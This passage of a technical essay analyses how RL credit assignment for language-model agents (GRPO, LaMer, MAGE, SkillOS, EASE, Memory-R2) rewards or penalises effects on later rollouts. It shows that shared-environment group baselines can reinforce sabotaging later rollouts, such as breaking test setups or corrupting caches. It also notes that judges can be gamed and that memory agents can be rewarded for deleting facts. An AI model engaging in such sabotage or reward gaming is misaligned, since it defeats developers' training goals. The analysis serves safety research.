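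When an agent collects rewards at several steps, GRPO, which uses a group's average reward as its baseline, credits later actions with rewards the agent already has. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says this introduces bias. That is true of the advantage at a particular step but not of the average update, because the earlier rewards were fixed before the action and so multiply a score that averages to zero.

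Individual updates are still noisy, which gives some support to Carlsmith's "initially." In the four-case example, a single rollout's push is either +2.25 or −2.75, while the average is −0.25. A batch of 64 rollouts will therefore push toward leaving scripts about one time in five. A baseline that accounts for the inherited script removes this noise. In the example, each advantage is then +0.5 or −0.5, and every rollout pushes by exactly −0.25.

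Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode by causal sensitivity, but he is concerned with whether training directly pressures the model to care about a consequence. When each rollout is rewarded only for its own result, training doesn't do this for effects on the next rollout. A script left in rollout k does raise the reward in rollout k + 1 and so changes the update that follows, which on a literal reading of the definition puts rollout k + 1 inside the incentivized episode. But the extra reward multiplies rollout k + 1's score function, and on average this doesn't make leaving a script more or less likely.

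### What the argument depends on

The update must credit each rollout only with its own reward. *MAGE* (2026) departs from this rule by design, adding the discounted returns of later episodes to the return of each earlier action.

The samples must also come from the policy being updated, or the update must correct for the difference. Suppose the current policy leaves scripts half the time, but the batch comes in equal parts from two older versions, each of which worked in its own directory. The first left scripts 90% of the time and the second 10%. Rollouts from the first version usually inherited a script, so their rewards are high, and they usually left one too. Rollouts from the second version usually did neither, and their rewards are low. If the update treats all these rollouts as samples from the current policy, the average push toward leaving scripts is +1.35, compared with −0.25 with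 fresh samples.

The standard correction weights each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. In this example, the weights restore the −0.25 exactly. Practical versions limit the correction. For example, the GRPO objective in *ClawGym II* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for agents that run inside a harness, clips the ratio to a range around 1, so some of the bias can return if the policy versions differ a lot. The lag between versions can be large for agents because their rollouts are long and vary in length. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that a group baseline increases the lag because it has to wait for the slowest rollout in the group.

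The baseline for a rollout must not depend on what the policy does in that rollout. It can be a constant, a prediction from the starting state, or an average over rollouts in other environments. GRPO normally meets this condition too, apart from a harmless rescaling because each rollout counts toward its own group's average. If all eight rollouts in a group start from copies of one snapshot containing a helper script that raises each reward by 10 points, the average also rises by 10 points and the advantages don't change. If the eight start from different inherited states but run separately, the group average is a poor baseline for each, which adds noise but doesn't favor any action. The condition fails when members of a group run one after another in the same environment.

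### Comparing rollouts that share an environment

Suppose the eight attempts at a bug take turns in one directory, and the update compares each with the average of all eight. Helping the next attempt then lowers the helper's own advantage, as it does when attempts share a directory at the same time. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a closely related problem, in which the policy writes K independent responses to a prompt and the reward for each depends on the others, for example because it includes a bonus for being different. The paper separates a response's effect on its own reward from its *externality*, the effect on the rewards of the rest of the group. The true gradient of the group's reward gives the externality a weight of +1, REINFORCE with an independent baseline gives it 0, and GRPO gives it −1/(K − 1). GRPO therefore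 penalizes a response for raising the others' rewards.

Their proof assumes that the responses are simultaneous and interchangeable, which rollouts in a sequence are not. No published derivation appears to cover the sequential case, but the proof adapts easily. The advantage of rollout k is its reward minus the average of all N rewards. Multiply by the score and take the average. Earlier rewards vanish as before, which leaves

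$$\mathbb{E}[A_k z_k] = \frac{N-1}{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_k z_k] - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j>k}\mathbb{E}[R_j z_k]\Big)$$

The cross-terms are back, with a negative sign. If an action costs a rollout c and gives the next rollout b, the action changes the rollout's advantage by

$$-\frac{(N-1)\,c + b}{N}$$

For the helper script in a group of eight, this is −(7 + 10)/8, or about −2.1. An independent baseline would have given −1. An action can also lower a rollout's own reward by 1 point and the next rollout's by 10, such as using a few turns to break the test setup. Here b is −10 and the change is (10 − 7)/8, or about +0.4, so the update reinforces the sabotage even though it lowers the rollout's own reward.

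| Group size N | Costs 1, gives the next rollout 10 | Costs 1, takes 10 from the next rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.50 | +4.50 |
| 4 | −3.25 | +1.75 |
| 8 | −2.13 | +0.38 |
| 11 | −1.82 | 0 |
| 16 | −1.56 | −0.31 |
| 64 | −1.14 | −0.83 |

Sabotage has a net benefit when 10 > N − 1, meaning N is below 11. The last rollout in the group has no one to sabotage but still gives up reward, so for a policy that behaves the same way at every position, sabotage breaks even on average at N = 10. These thresholds depend only on the ratio between the reward the next agent loses and the reward the saboteur gives up. With rewards of 0 and 1, they would be the same if an agent gave up 5 percentage points of its own chance of passing to lower the next agent's by 50.

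Larger groups may not remove the incentive for sabotage, even though both columns approach −1, the action's effect on the rollout's own reward, because damage to a persistent environment can last. Suppose an action lowers the rollout's own reward by 1 and the reward of every later rollout in the group by h, and the damage from different rollouts adds up. The action then changes the first rollout's advantage by (N − 1)(h − 1)/N, which is positive whenever h exceeds 1. Averaged over all positions, the change is positive whenever h exceeds 2. Neither condition depends on N, so even in a group of 64, an action that takes only 3 points from each later rollout can increase the advantage of the rollout that takes it.

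The same inequality appears in biology. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) discusses a result that natural selection favors indiscriminate harm in a population of N individuals if −c − b/(N − 1) is positive, where c is the cost to the actor and b is the effect on those harmed. With c = 1 and b = −10, this again requires N below 11. Earlier authors called such behavior spiteful, but Patel and colleagues argue that it is selfish because it reduces the competition that the actor or its offspring face. The same can be said of the sabotaging rollout, since sabotage lowers its reward but raises its advantage, which is what the update uses.

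Gao, Shi and colleagues found some evidence that the reversed sign matters in practice. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country would. The reward encouraged the model's answers to match the real distribution, partly by penalizing agreement between responses in a group. With two responses per question, GRPO pushed the model toward the most popular answer, and its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. REINFORCE reduced the error to 0.13, and a corrected method, Team-GRPO, reduced it to 0.08. GRPO did better with larger groups, but its error was still about 0.18 with either four or eight responses. Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation did not fix the problem.

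The interaction in that experiment came from the reward function, and each response was a single letter, so the result may not carry over to agents sabotaging a shared directory. An agent would first have to try sabotage often enough for the update to reinforce it, and few agents break test setups at random. The penalty on helping requires no unusual exploration, since agents already leave useful files behind. It also seems easy to introduce by mistake, because someone who reuses containers to save startup time may not realize that this changes the training objective.

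Under this kind of comparison, later rollouts in the group do lie inside the incentivized episode, because the update depends on how an action affects them. It makes the policy more likely to harm them. Team-GRPO reverses this by crediting each response with what it adds to the group's reward. That would be the wrong correction for a developer who wants the agent to ignore later rollouts, since it gives leaving the helper script a credit of +9. Gao, Shi and colleagues also derive an estimator that gives externalities a weight of zero, which requires recomputing the other rewards as if the response had never existed. This takes little compute for a diversity bonus, but in a shared directory it would mean running every later rollout again. Comparing each rollout with attempts in other environments is simpler and avoids the problem.

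### What carryover still does

Even when the update gives an agent no credit for helping later rollouts, it rewards the agent for using what earlier ones left. Running an inherited script is an action in the current rollout, and the agent receives the 10 points before that rollout ends. If agents at first ignore such scripts, training will teach them to look in the directory and run what they find. *CoReMem* trains a policy to use notes written by a frozen model, so the policy learns to use notes but not to write them.

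Whether looking for a script is worthwhile depends on how often rollouts leave one. Suppose looking uses turns worth half a point. It is then worthwhile as long as more than 5% of rollouts leave a script. While scripts are common, the policy gets better at finding them but gradually stops writing them. Once fewer than 5% of rollouts leave one, training begins to discourage looking too, and the agents may lose the habit of using inherited work. This decline doesn't happen if something other than the policy, such as a developer or a separate model, supplies the scripts.

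The update also does not discourage a rollout from leaving things behind when this leaves its own reward intact. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three versions of their dilemma by how cooperation affects the agent's current reward. Cooperation lowers that reward in the *incentive-opposed* version, does not change it in the *incentive-orthogonal* version, and raises it in the *incentive-compatible* version. They included the last two partly as a check, because an agent may cooperate there through chance or imperfect optimization, with no bias toward the future.

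In the orthogonal version, training has no expected effect on how often the agent leaves things behind. Suppose an agent writes a scratch file while working and doesn't delete it. If deleting the file wouldn't change the test result, training gives the policy no reason to start or stop deleting files. The rate at which it leaves them will stay near its pretraining level, with some drift that may not be entirely random, since every action in a rollout gets the same credit. If careful rollouts tend both to pass the tests and to leave notes, reinforcing them could make notes more common even though the notes don't help. That effect should fade if the policy learns to be careful without leaving notes, but the reward doesn't require this.

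In the compatible version, training encourages the behavior. An agent may write a script that reproduces a bug because it needs to see the bug. The script improves the agent's own result enough to justify the effort, and the next agent inherits a working reproduction. Much of what a coding agent leaves in a repository is probably of this kind, including the fix itself. Regularly leaving useful scripts therefore doesn't show that agents are preparing for later rollouts. A better test is whether they would still write the scripts when doing so lowers their own reward on net, since only then does the own-reward update clearly predict that the habit will decline.

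Training can select against these behaviors, even though they don't lower the rollout's own reward, if the rollouts share an environment and a group average. If one of eight rollouts leaves a script that gives the next rollout 10 points, and writing it doesn't change the author's own reward, the author's advantage falls by 10/8, or 1.25. The update favors writing the script only if it raises the author's own reward by more than 10/7, or about 1.4 points. Sabotage that doesn't lower the saboteur's own reward, such as leaving a corrupted cache, raises its advantage at any group size.

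## When a chain of tasks is rewarded as a whole

If the update credits each rollout only with its own result, agents learn to stop leaving helper scripts, because the 10 points a script adds on later tasks never enter the return of the rollout that wrote it. To train agents to prepare for later tasks, a developer has to include those points in that return. The most direct way is to wait until the later tasks finish and add their rewards. To avoid waiting, the developer can instead add an estimate of the leftover state's value or a judge's score of how useful the work looks.

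Most recent training systems for language-model agents wait for the results of later tasks before assigning credit. They carry text such as reflections, skills or remembered facts from one task to the next, rather than a repository. But their credit rules don't depend on what carries over, so a developer could apply the same rules to agents that share a directory.

### Adding later rewards to the return

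*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to improve over several attempts at the same task. Its system, LaMer, groups up to three attempts, called episodes, into a trial, which ends as soon as one succeeds. The environment resets after each attempt, but the record of the attempt stays in the agent's context, along with the agent's written reflection on what went wrong.

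An action at step t of episode n gets the return

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary return within the episode. The sum adds the whole return of every later episode in the trial, multiplied by the cross-episode discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ once for each episode boundary in between. The default discount is 0.6, so an action in the first episode gets credit for 60% of the second episode's return and 36% of the third's. The sum doesn't depend on $t$, so every action in an episode gets the same credit for later episodes.

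Suppose three bug-fixing rollouts share a directory and the developer uses this formula. Leaving a helper script lowers a rollout's own reward by 1 point and raises the next rollout's by 10, so it changes the return by 10γ − 1, where γ is the cross-episode discount. This change is positive whenever γ exceeds 0.1, and it is +5 when γ is 0.6. In the third rollout, leaving a script changes the return by −1 at any discount, because the trial has no fourth rollout to benefit.

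If a policy's input shows which rollout it is in, the policy will learn to leave scripts in the first two rollouts but not in the third. LaMer's agent has this information because its context contains the earlier attempts. Otherwise, the policy must leave scripts at the same rate in every rollout. In a chain of N rollouts, the combined incentive to leave scripts is then proportional to (N − 1)(10γ − 1) − 1. This is positive when γ exceeds N/(10(N − 1)), which is 0.15 for three rollouts and about 0.11 for ten.

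All of this assumes that the next agent runs the script. If it does so only a fraction u of the time, leaving the script is worth 10γu − 1, so at a discount of 0.6 the update favors leaving it only when u is above about 17%. Early in training, agents may ignore what they find in the directory. Training would then discourage writing scripts even though the formula counts later rewards, so agents have to learn to write scripts while they are also learning to use them.

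In LaMer's experiments, earlier attempts help later ones by leaving behind information. For example, a cautious agent might succeed on half its attempts and learn nothing from failure, while a curious agent might succeed on only 20% of first attempts but 90% of later ones. If each success is worth 1 point, the first action's expected return depends on the discount as follows.

| Cross-episode discount | Cautious agent | Curious agent |
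|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The curious agent has the higher return when the discount factor is above about 0.69. Below that, the update favors caution, even though the curious agent solves 99% of tasks within three attempts and the cautious one solves 88%.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, MineSweeper, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The strongest ordinary method they compared with LaMer was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update. GiGPO's attempts were independent, while LaMer grouped its attempts into eight trials of up to three attempts each. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

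| Environment | Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt and much better by the third. (The paper's abstract swaps the gains on these two environments.) We would expect this from an agent that gives up reward now for more reward later, but it isn't conclusive, because LaMer's policy also trained with earlier attempts in its context. Some of the gain may come from learning to read those attempts rather than from getting credit for producing them.

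The experiments that varied only the discount are better evidence about the credit itself. Results were best at intermediate discounts such as 0.6 in Sokoban and WebShop, and at larger ones such as 0.9 in MineSweeper. This is probably because a lost game of MineSweeper reveals where some of the mines are, and the next attempt starts on the same board. In Sokoban there is less to discover, since the agent can see the whole board from the start.

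The reflections are an especially clear case of cross-episode credit. The agent writes each one after an attempt ends, so it can't affect that attempt's score, and training on that score alone wouldn't favor good reflections over bad ones. LaMer instead trains each reflection on the next episode's reward. In a comparison of what to keep in context, an agent that saw only its reflections solved 56.4% of Sokoban tasks, while one that saw only the raw records of its attempts solved 34.8%. The difference was smaller in WebShop, at 92.8% against 89.3%.

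### Rewarding improvement over the previous episode

*MAGE* also gives an agent three episodes on the same task or against the same opponent, but replaces each episode's reward with the improvement over the one before. If $R_n$ is the reward of episode n, and $R_0$ is zero, the agent receives

$$D_n = R_n - R_{n-1}$$

The differences in reward between consecutive episodes add up to the final reward $R_N$, because all the other terms cancel. An objective that sums these differences therefore ignores how well the agent does before the last episode. For this reason, *MAGE* emphasizes the third episode and beyond in its evaluation, and it states that the policy has no incentive to maximize reward in the first two.

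This isn't quite true of the update, because the return discounts later episodes by 0.6. If we ignore the discount within each episode, an action's return includes its own episode's reward with weight +1 in $D_n$ and −0.6 in the next episode's difference, for a net weight of 0.4. The last episode has no later difference, so its reward has weight 1.

The weights on other episodes depend on how one reads the formula in *MAGE*. LaMer adds the later episodes' own rewards, but the formula in *MAGE* adds their full returns. Each of those returns already includes credit for the episodes after it, so the third episode's improvement counts twice toward actions in the first. This may be a notation error, since *MAGE* describes its return as inspired by LaMer's. The next table compares the weights at a discount of 0.6.

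| Action taken in | Reward of | LaMer | *MAGE*, adding later improvements | *MAGE*, formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | Episode 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Episode 1 | Episode 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| Episode 1 | Episode 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Episode 2 | Episode 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Episode 2 | Episode 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Episode 3 | Episode 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The negative entry matters for the helper script. If a rollout in position one leaves a script, the second rollout gains 10 points, so the third rollout's improvement is 10 points smaller. With the printed formula, the update discourages the script by 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. If the formula adds only later improvements, the update favors the script by 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. In position two, the update favors the script by 5.6 on both readings.

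A reward for improvement also makes the policy more likely to give up reward in one episode to gain reward in a later one. Under LaMer's rule, giving up 1 point in the second episode is worthwhile only if it brings more than about 1.7 points in the third. With the improvement reward, a gain of two thirds of a point is enough. The update then favors some trades that lower the total reward over the three episodes, which is deliberate, since the aim is an agent that does well in the final episode.

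The results of *MAGE* fit this design. On WebShop, its agent solved 66.4% of tasks on the first attempt and all of them by the fifth. In Sokoban, its success rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3%. This table gives success rates by the last attempt for models trained from the same Qwen3-4B model.

| Environment | GiGPO | LaMer | *MAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
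| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |

In these runs LaMer did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban and WebShop, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found. One difference is that *MAGE* lets the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues turned this reasoning off when generating attempts. The benefit of adding later rewards to the return seems to depend a lot on the setup.

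*MAGE* also reports an ablation that kept the three-episode structure and changed only the reward. When each episode received only its own reward, final success was lower than with the improvement reward, but the agents still got better from one attempt to the next. As with inherited scripts, an agent can learn to use its notes without being rewarded for writing them.

### One score for a group of tasks

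Zhu and colleagues trained a policy to use a library of skills that another model wrote. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains only the model that writes the skills, a Qwen3-8B curator. An executor with fixed weights attempts one task after another and retrieves up to five relevant skills for each. After every task, the curator reads the record of what happened and adds, rewrites or deletes skills.

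The curator has no task of its own, so its reward has to come from what the executor does afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues put related tasks into groups, ten to a group for household and shopping tasks and between five and twelve for reasoning problems. The store is empty at the start of each group. For a group G, the main part of the reward is

$$r^{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{i=2}^{|G|} \mathbb{1}(\text{task } i \text{ succeeds})$$

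Task 1 doesn't count, because the executor attempts it before the curator has written anything. The other tasks count equally, with no discount for later ones. An earlier edit is worth more because more tasks follow it. Suppose an edit raises the success rate on every later task by 18 percentage points. It adds 18 points to the group's average if made after task 1, 10 points after task 5, 2 points after task 9, and nothing after task 10.

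The update gives every edit in a run the same advantage, regardless of these distinctions. That advantage comes from running the whole ten-task sequence eight times and comparing the total rewards. The ninth edit therefore gets full credit for successes on tasks 2 to 8, which had already happened. By the argument about windfalls in the previous section, this doesn't bias the average update, because those results don't depend on the ninth edit, but it does add a lot of noise. Each run has its own copy of the store, so an edit can't affect the runs it competes with, and there is no incentive for sabotage as there is in a shared directory.

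The curator also earns reward, with less delay, for issuing valid commands, keeping the store short, and producing skills that a judge approves of. The last edit can't affect any task in the group, so the curator learns how to make that edit only from these rewards.

With the trained curator, a Qwen3-8B executor succeeded on 61.2% of ALFWorld tasks. The same executor reached 47.9% with no store, 53.1% with an untrained Qwen3-8B curator, and 50.7% when the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the skills. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a curator on random sequences of tasks instead of related ones, success fell to 57.3%. This makes sense, since a later task can only reward an edit that is relevant to it. But the standard deviation over three runs of the main result was 4.6 points, so the drop could be partly chance. During training, the curator went from mostly adding skills to rewriting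 old ones more often.

*EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) keeps this reward and the groups of ten tasks but does not give every edit the same credit. An edit must pass two tests, called gates, to affect the weights. It passes the first if, on a later task, the executor retrieves a skill that the edit touched, or would have retrieved one had the edit not been made, so deleting a bad skill can also earn credit. It passes the second if, on at least one of those later tasks, the executor's actions differ from what it does without skills by more than ordinary random variation. The method measures this difference against four runs recorded earlier with no skills available.

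One likely reason this helps is that many edits go unused. On ALFWorld, only 48.6% of the skill versions edited by SkillOS curators were retrieved during the next 20 tasks, compared with 66.7% for EASE. The edits that were not retrieved could hardly have affected the results, but they would still have shared in the credit during training. Removing both tests lowered success by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the executor. Selecting the same number of edits at random did no better than removing the tests, so the benefit comes from choosing the right edits and not from updating on fewer of them.

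The tests don't measure whether an edit was good, so a skill that changes the executor's actions for the worse also passes and then receives whatever advantage the whole run earned. Xiong and Tan describe the method as approximate. They also accept that the final edit of each group gets no training signal, not even from the judge, because there is no later task to use it in.

Because the curators were rewarded for later success, they also learned what helps the particular executor they trained with. Xiong and Tan trained three SkillOS curators, each with a different executor, and tested each curator with all three executors. Each curator did best with the executor it had trained with, and mismatched pairs trailed by 2.3 to 10 points.

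### Grading the final memory

A long conversation raises the same problem, since what an agent writes down in one session may only matter many sessions later. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, train a 7-billion-parameter model to read a conversation session by session and maintain a bank of remembered facts. Afterwards, another model answers questions using only the memory. Each question has a label for the session that contains the evidence, and the reward for what the agent did in session t is

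$$r_t = \text{accuracy on questions about session } t - \lambda \cdot \text{penalty for excess length}$$

The system computes both terms from the memory after the final session. A fact from session 3 therefore earns credit only if it is still in memory then, so the agent has a reason to write it in a form that will survive 20 more sessions of editing.

The agent has less reason to preserve facts recorded in earlier sessions. Suppose the memory is over its length limit and the agent deletes a fact from session 3 during session 20. The length penalty falls, which raises the reward for session 20. The question that needed the fact belongs to session 3, so the lost points count against the actions in session 3, which didn't cause the loss. Unless a question about session 20 also needs the deleted fact, the update as written rewards the deletion. Scoring each session on every question would remove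 this incentive, but each session's reward would then include the results of all the others, which is the noise the labels were meant to avoid.

Yan and colleagues focus on a different problem, which is that GRPO compares rewards across rollouts even after they have written different things and no longer work from the same memory. They call the resulting credit noisy or biased. As with separate rollouts that inherit different directories, the effect should be mostly noise, but the noise can be severe. For example, a good edit to an already corrupt memory may score below a careless edit to a good one.

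One remedy is to rerun single sessions. The system picks sessions at random. For each one, it copies the memory that one of the rollouts had just before the session and runs the session several times from that copy. It grades the memory right after each run, using only the questions about that session, and compares the scores. Any difference then comes from what the agent did in the session.

The agent can't learn from these reruns what happens later, because they are graded before the next session starts. It learns that only from the reward based on the final memory. Training therefore combines a precise signal limited to one session with a noisy one that extends to the end of the conversation. Yan and colleagues start with conversations of 8 sessions, then use 16, then 32, because training on long conversations was unstable before the model had learned the basic operations.

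### Estimating what the leftover state is worth

Researchers had to decide how to handle cut-offs long before language-model agents existed. A simulated robot learning to walk might get 1,000 steps before the simulator resets. Walking has no natural end, so the limit exists only for convenience in training. If the code treats the limit as a real ending, the robot gets no credit or blame for anything that would have happened next, even if it was about to fall.

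Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two cases. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a timed game, and the agent should then be able to see how much time remains. When the limit is only a convenience, the learner should add an estimate of what the agent would have earned from there:

$$G_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{\,l-t}\, r_l + \gamma^{\,T-t}\, V(s_T)$$

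$V(s_T)$ is the estimated value of the state at the cut-off. Tasks that never end, such as controlling a heating system, need similar estimates throughout, so the learner cuts the stream of experience into segments and estimates the value of the state at the end of each one. Proximal Policy Optimization can make these estimates with the second model it already uses for its baseline.

If a directory survives for the whole of training, the rollouts that use it form a task of this kind, with a reward at the end of each rollout. The developer can treat the end of a rollout as a real ending, which leaves the incentive to help later rollouts hidden, or treat it as a cut-off and add γV for the directory left behind. If the model that estimates V has learned to add 10 points for a helper script, leaving one changes the return by 10γ − 1, as in LaMer's formula. But there is no final rollout in which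 leaving a script only lowers the return, because every rollout gets an estimate at its end.

The incentive then fades with the discount and stops entirely only at the end of training, Carlsmith's outer limit. An effect ten rollouts away is weighted at 0.6% with a discount factor of 0.6 per rollout, and at 60% with a factor of 0.95.

A developer could accidentally reward a chain of tasks as a whole. When a rollout runs out of turns, training code may add V, the value model's estimate of future reward. This is harmless if V covers only what the same attempt might still have earned. But if the code joins successive rollouts in one directory into a single stream and trains the value model on rewards from both sides of the join, V will also include the next rollout's reward.

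A value model's estimate can lengthen the incentivized episode, even though Carlsmith excludes consequences that a supervisor merely predicts, because the value model keeps learning from the rewards that later arrive. If scripts stop helping, V falls for directories with scripts, and so does the policy's credit for leaving scripts behind. Training therefore responds to what happens in later rollouts, but only after a delay and only for kinds of states that the value model has learned to recognize. Until it catches up, the policy can earn credit for leaving things that the value model overrates.

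None of the five systems described above uses a learned value at the boundary. This may be partly to save compute, since they use GRPO or one of its relatives, which avoid training a second model.

Work on robots has long used later skills to shape earlier ones. In skill chaining (Konidaris and Barto, 2009), the agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal. It then learns another that reaches a state from which the first skill works, and continues backward until the chain reaches the starting point. In *Adversarial Skill Chaining*, Lee and colleagues (2021) had robots assemble furniture by running separately trained skills in sequence. The earlier skills often ended in positions that the later ones couldn't start from, so the method rewarded each skill for ending in a state that resembled the next skill's usual starting states. This takes less computation than running the next skill to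 see how well it does.

### Judges of future usefulness

A judge scores a piece of work as soon as it exists. In SkillOS, the judge is Qwen3-32B, which is prompted to check whether a skill is general, whether related future tasks could plausibly need it, whether its instructions are concrete enough to act on, and whether the task record supports its claims. It then marks the skill as valid or not.

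The judge gives this score before any later task runs, and the results of those tasks never change it. Like the supervisor's prediction in Carlsmith's example, the score therefore doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the judge makes leaving something useful *incentive-compatible*, because the agent gets the reward immediately. If a judge gave more than 1 point for a helper script, training would favor writing scripts even if no later rollout ran them or there were no later rollouts.

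The policy learns to produce skills that the judge rates as likely to be useful. How well those ratings match real usefulness depends on the information the judge is given. In the prompt that Ouyang and colleagues print, the judge is told to check whether the record supports the skill's claims, but it receives only the text of the skill. A skill that confidently describes a nonexistent shortcut could therefore pass.

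In SkillOS this danger is small, because the judge's score has a weight of only 0.1. In a group of ten tasks, the judge's approval of one set of edits adds 0.01 to the reward, while turning one later task from a failure into a success adds 0.11. Removing the judge lowered success on ALFWorld from 61.2% to 58.6%, again a difference that chance could explain. EASE uses the same judge with the same weight, but counts its score only for edits that pass the two tests. A judge seems most useful as an early hint that later results can overrule, because relying on it alone would train agents to get high scores from the judge.

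### Where the incentive ends

With LaMer's formula, the return of an action in the first episode includes the reward of the third, so the learner can't use the first episode in an update until the third is over. The tasks also have to run one after another. Jiang and colleagues report that, with only three episodes per trial, training took about twice as long as ordinary training on the same number of attempts.

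The delay before the reward grows with the length of the chain. If a bug fix takes 20 minutes, ten in sequence take more than three hours, while ten independent ones could run in parallel in 20 minutes. A chain of several of the long software projects that Zeng and colleagues built would take days. In Cursor's live training, the policy could be updated several times before a returning user supplied the next reward, and the learner would have to correct for those changes.

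Noise also limits the length of the chain. In a ten-task group where the executor passes half its tasks, the average over the nine tasks that count has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points from chance alone, if the results are independent. An edit that raises the chance of success on one later task by 20 points moves that average by only 2.2. A discount limits the noise because distant tasks contribute less to the total. With a discount of 0.6, the variance of the summed return stays below about 1.6 times that of a single task, however long the chain. But the discount also reduces the credit for distant effects, so a benefit five tasks later counts for only 8% of its size.

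Developers therefore choose a fixed length and start again from nothing.

| System | What carries over | What an action earns from later tasks | Where the credit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer (Jiang and colleagues) | Records of attempts and reflections | 60% of the next attempt's reward, 36% of the one after | The third attempt, or the first success |
| *MAGE* | Reflections | A share of later improvements | The third episode |
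| SkillOS (Ouyang and colleagues) | Skills | Average success on every task after the first | The last task in the group, usually the tenth |
| EASE (Xiong and Tan) | Skills | The same average, if the edit passes both tests | The tenth task |
| Memory-R2 (Yan and colleagues) | Remembered facts | Answers from the final memory about the same session | The end of the conversation, after 8, 16 or 32 sessions |

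Within these limits, the incentivized episode is longer than a single task. The developer might still call each attempt or session an episode, as Jiang and colleagues do, but training responds to consequences up to the end of the trial, which comes very soon after an action late in the chain. If a curator edits skills after each of ten tasks, the incentive for an edit extends about four and a half tasks ahead on average.

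One chain can affect the next unless the developer clears what it left behind. LaMer begins each trial with an empty context and SkillOS begins each group with an empty store, so the last task has nothing to pass on. If a developer kept the store from one group to the next to save time, the last edit in one group would affect the first task in the next, and no update would credit it for that effect. In a group of ten tasks, the curator would have a reason to prepare for the next task after each of the first nine but not after the tenth. Deployed curators work with a store that carries over like this all the time. Xiong and Tan tested their curator on a sequence of 134 tasks without ever emptying the store, although no edit in training had been rewarded for its effect on an eleventh task.

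## Selection between policies and correlation with inherited state

An update that credits each rollout only with its own result trains a policy to stop helping later rollouts. But developers also train several versions of a policy and keep the best one, filter the data, and mix rollouts from different versions. Any of these steps can favor a policy that prepares for later rollouts if the policy's own earlier work shapes the environment in which it is scored.

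Krueger and colleagues showed this with learners so small that a single number describes the whole policy. They call their experiments the first published method for finding out whether a learning algorithm hides or reveals an incentive. (An earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, had introduced the idea.)

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

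In the main experiment, an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on this choice and its previous one.

| Previous step | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 on the next step, so it is like leaving a helper script, but the amounts are smaller. An agent that always cooperates gets a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½.

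The discount is zero, so each step counts as its own episode and the agent is supposed to defect. Krueger and colleagues call the setup a unit test, which a learning algorithm passes if its agents learn to defect and fails if they mostly cooperate. They kept the problem very simple so that an agent wouldn't miss a revealed incentive just because the task was too hard.

The agent can't see its previous action, so its policy consists of one probability, p, of cooperating. With the previous action fixed, raising p lowers the expected reward at a rate of ½, and REINFORCE with a discount of zero responds only to this. But if p stays the same from one step to the next, the average reward is

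$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)$$

which rises with p at the same rate of ½. A process that compares whole policies by their average reward therefore pushes p in the opposite direction from the update.

Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They ranked learners by reward on the last step of each T-step interval. Because the method copies weights as well as settings, it can directly spread a tendency to cooperate.

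With REINFORCE alone, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. When population-based training was added, they often did, although the rewards and the discount were the same. This required a large enough population (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and short intervals between selection steps. Krueger and colleagues explain that a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and that short intervals allow more rounds of selection. Short intervals also leave less time for REINFORCE to push the surviving learners back toward defecting.

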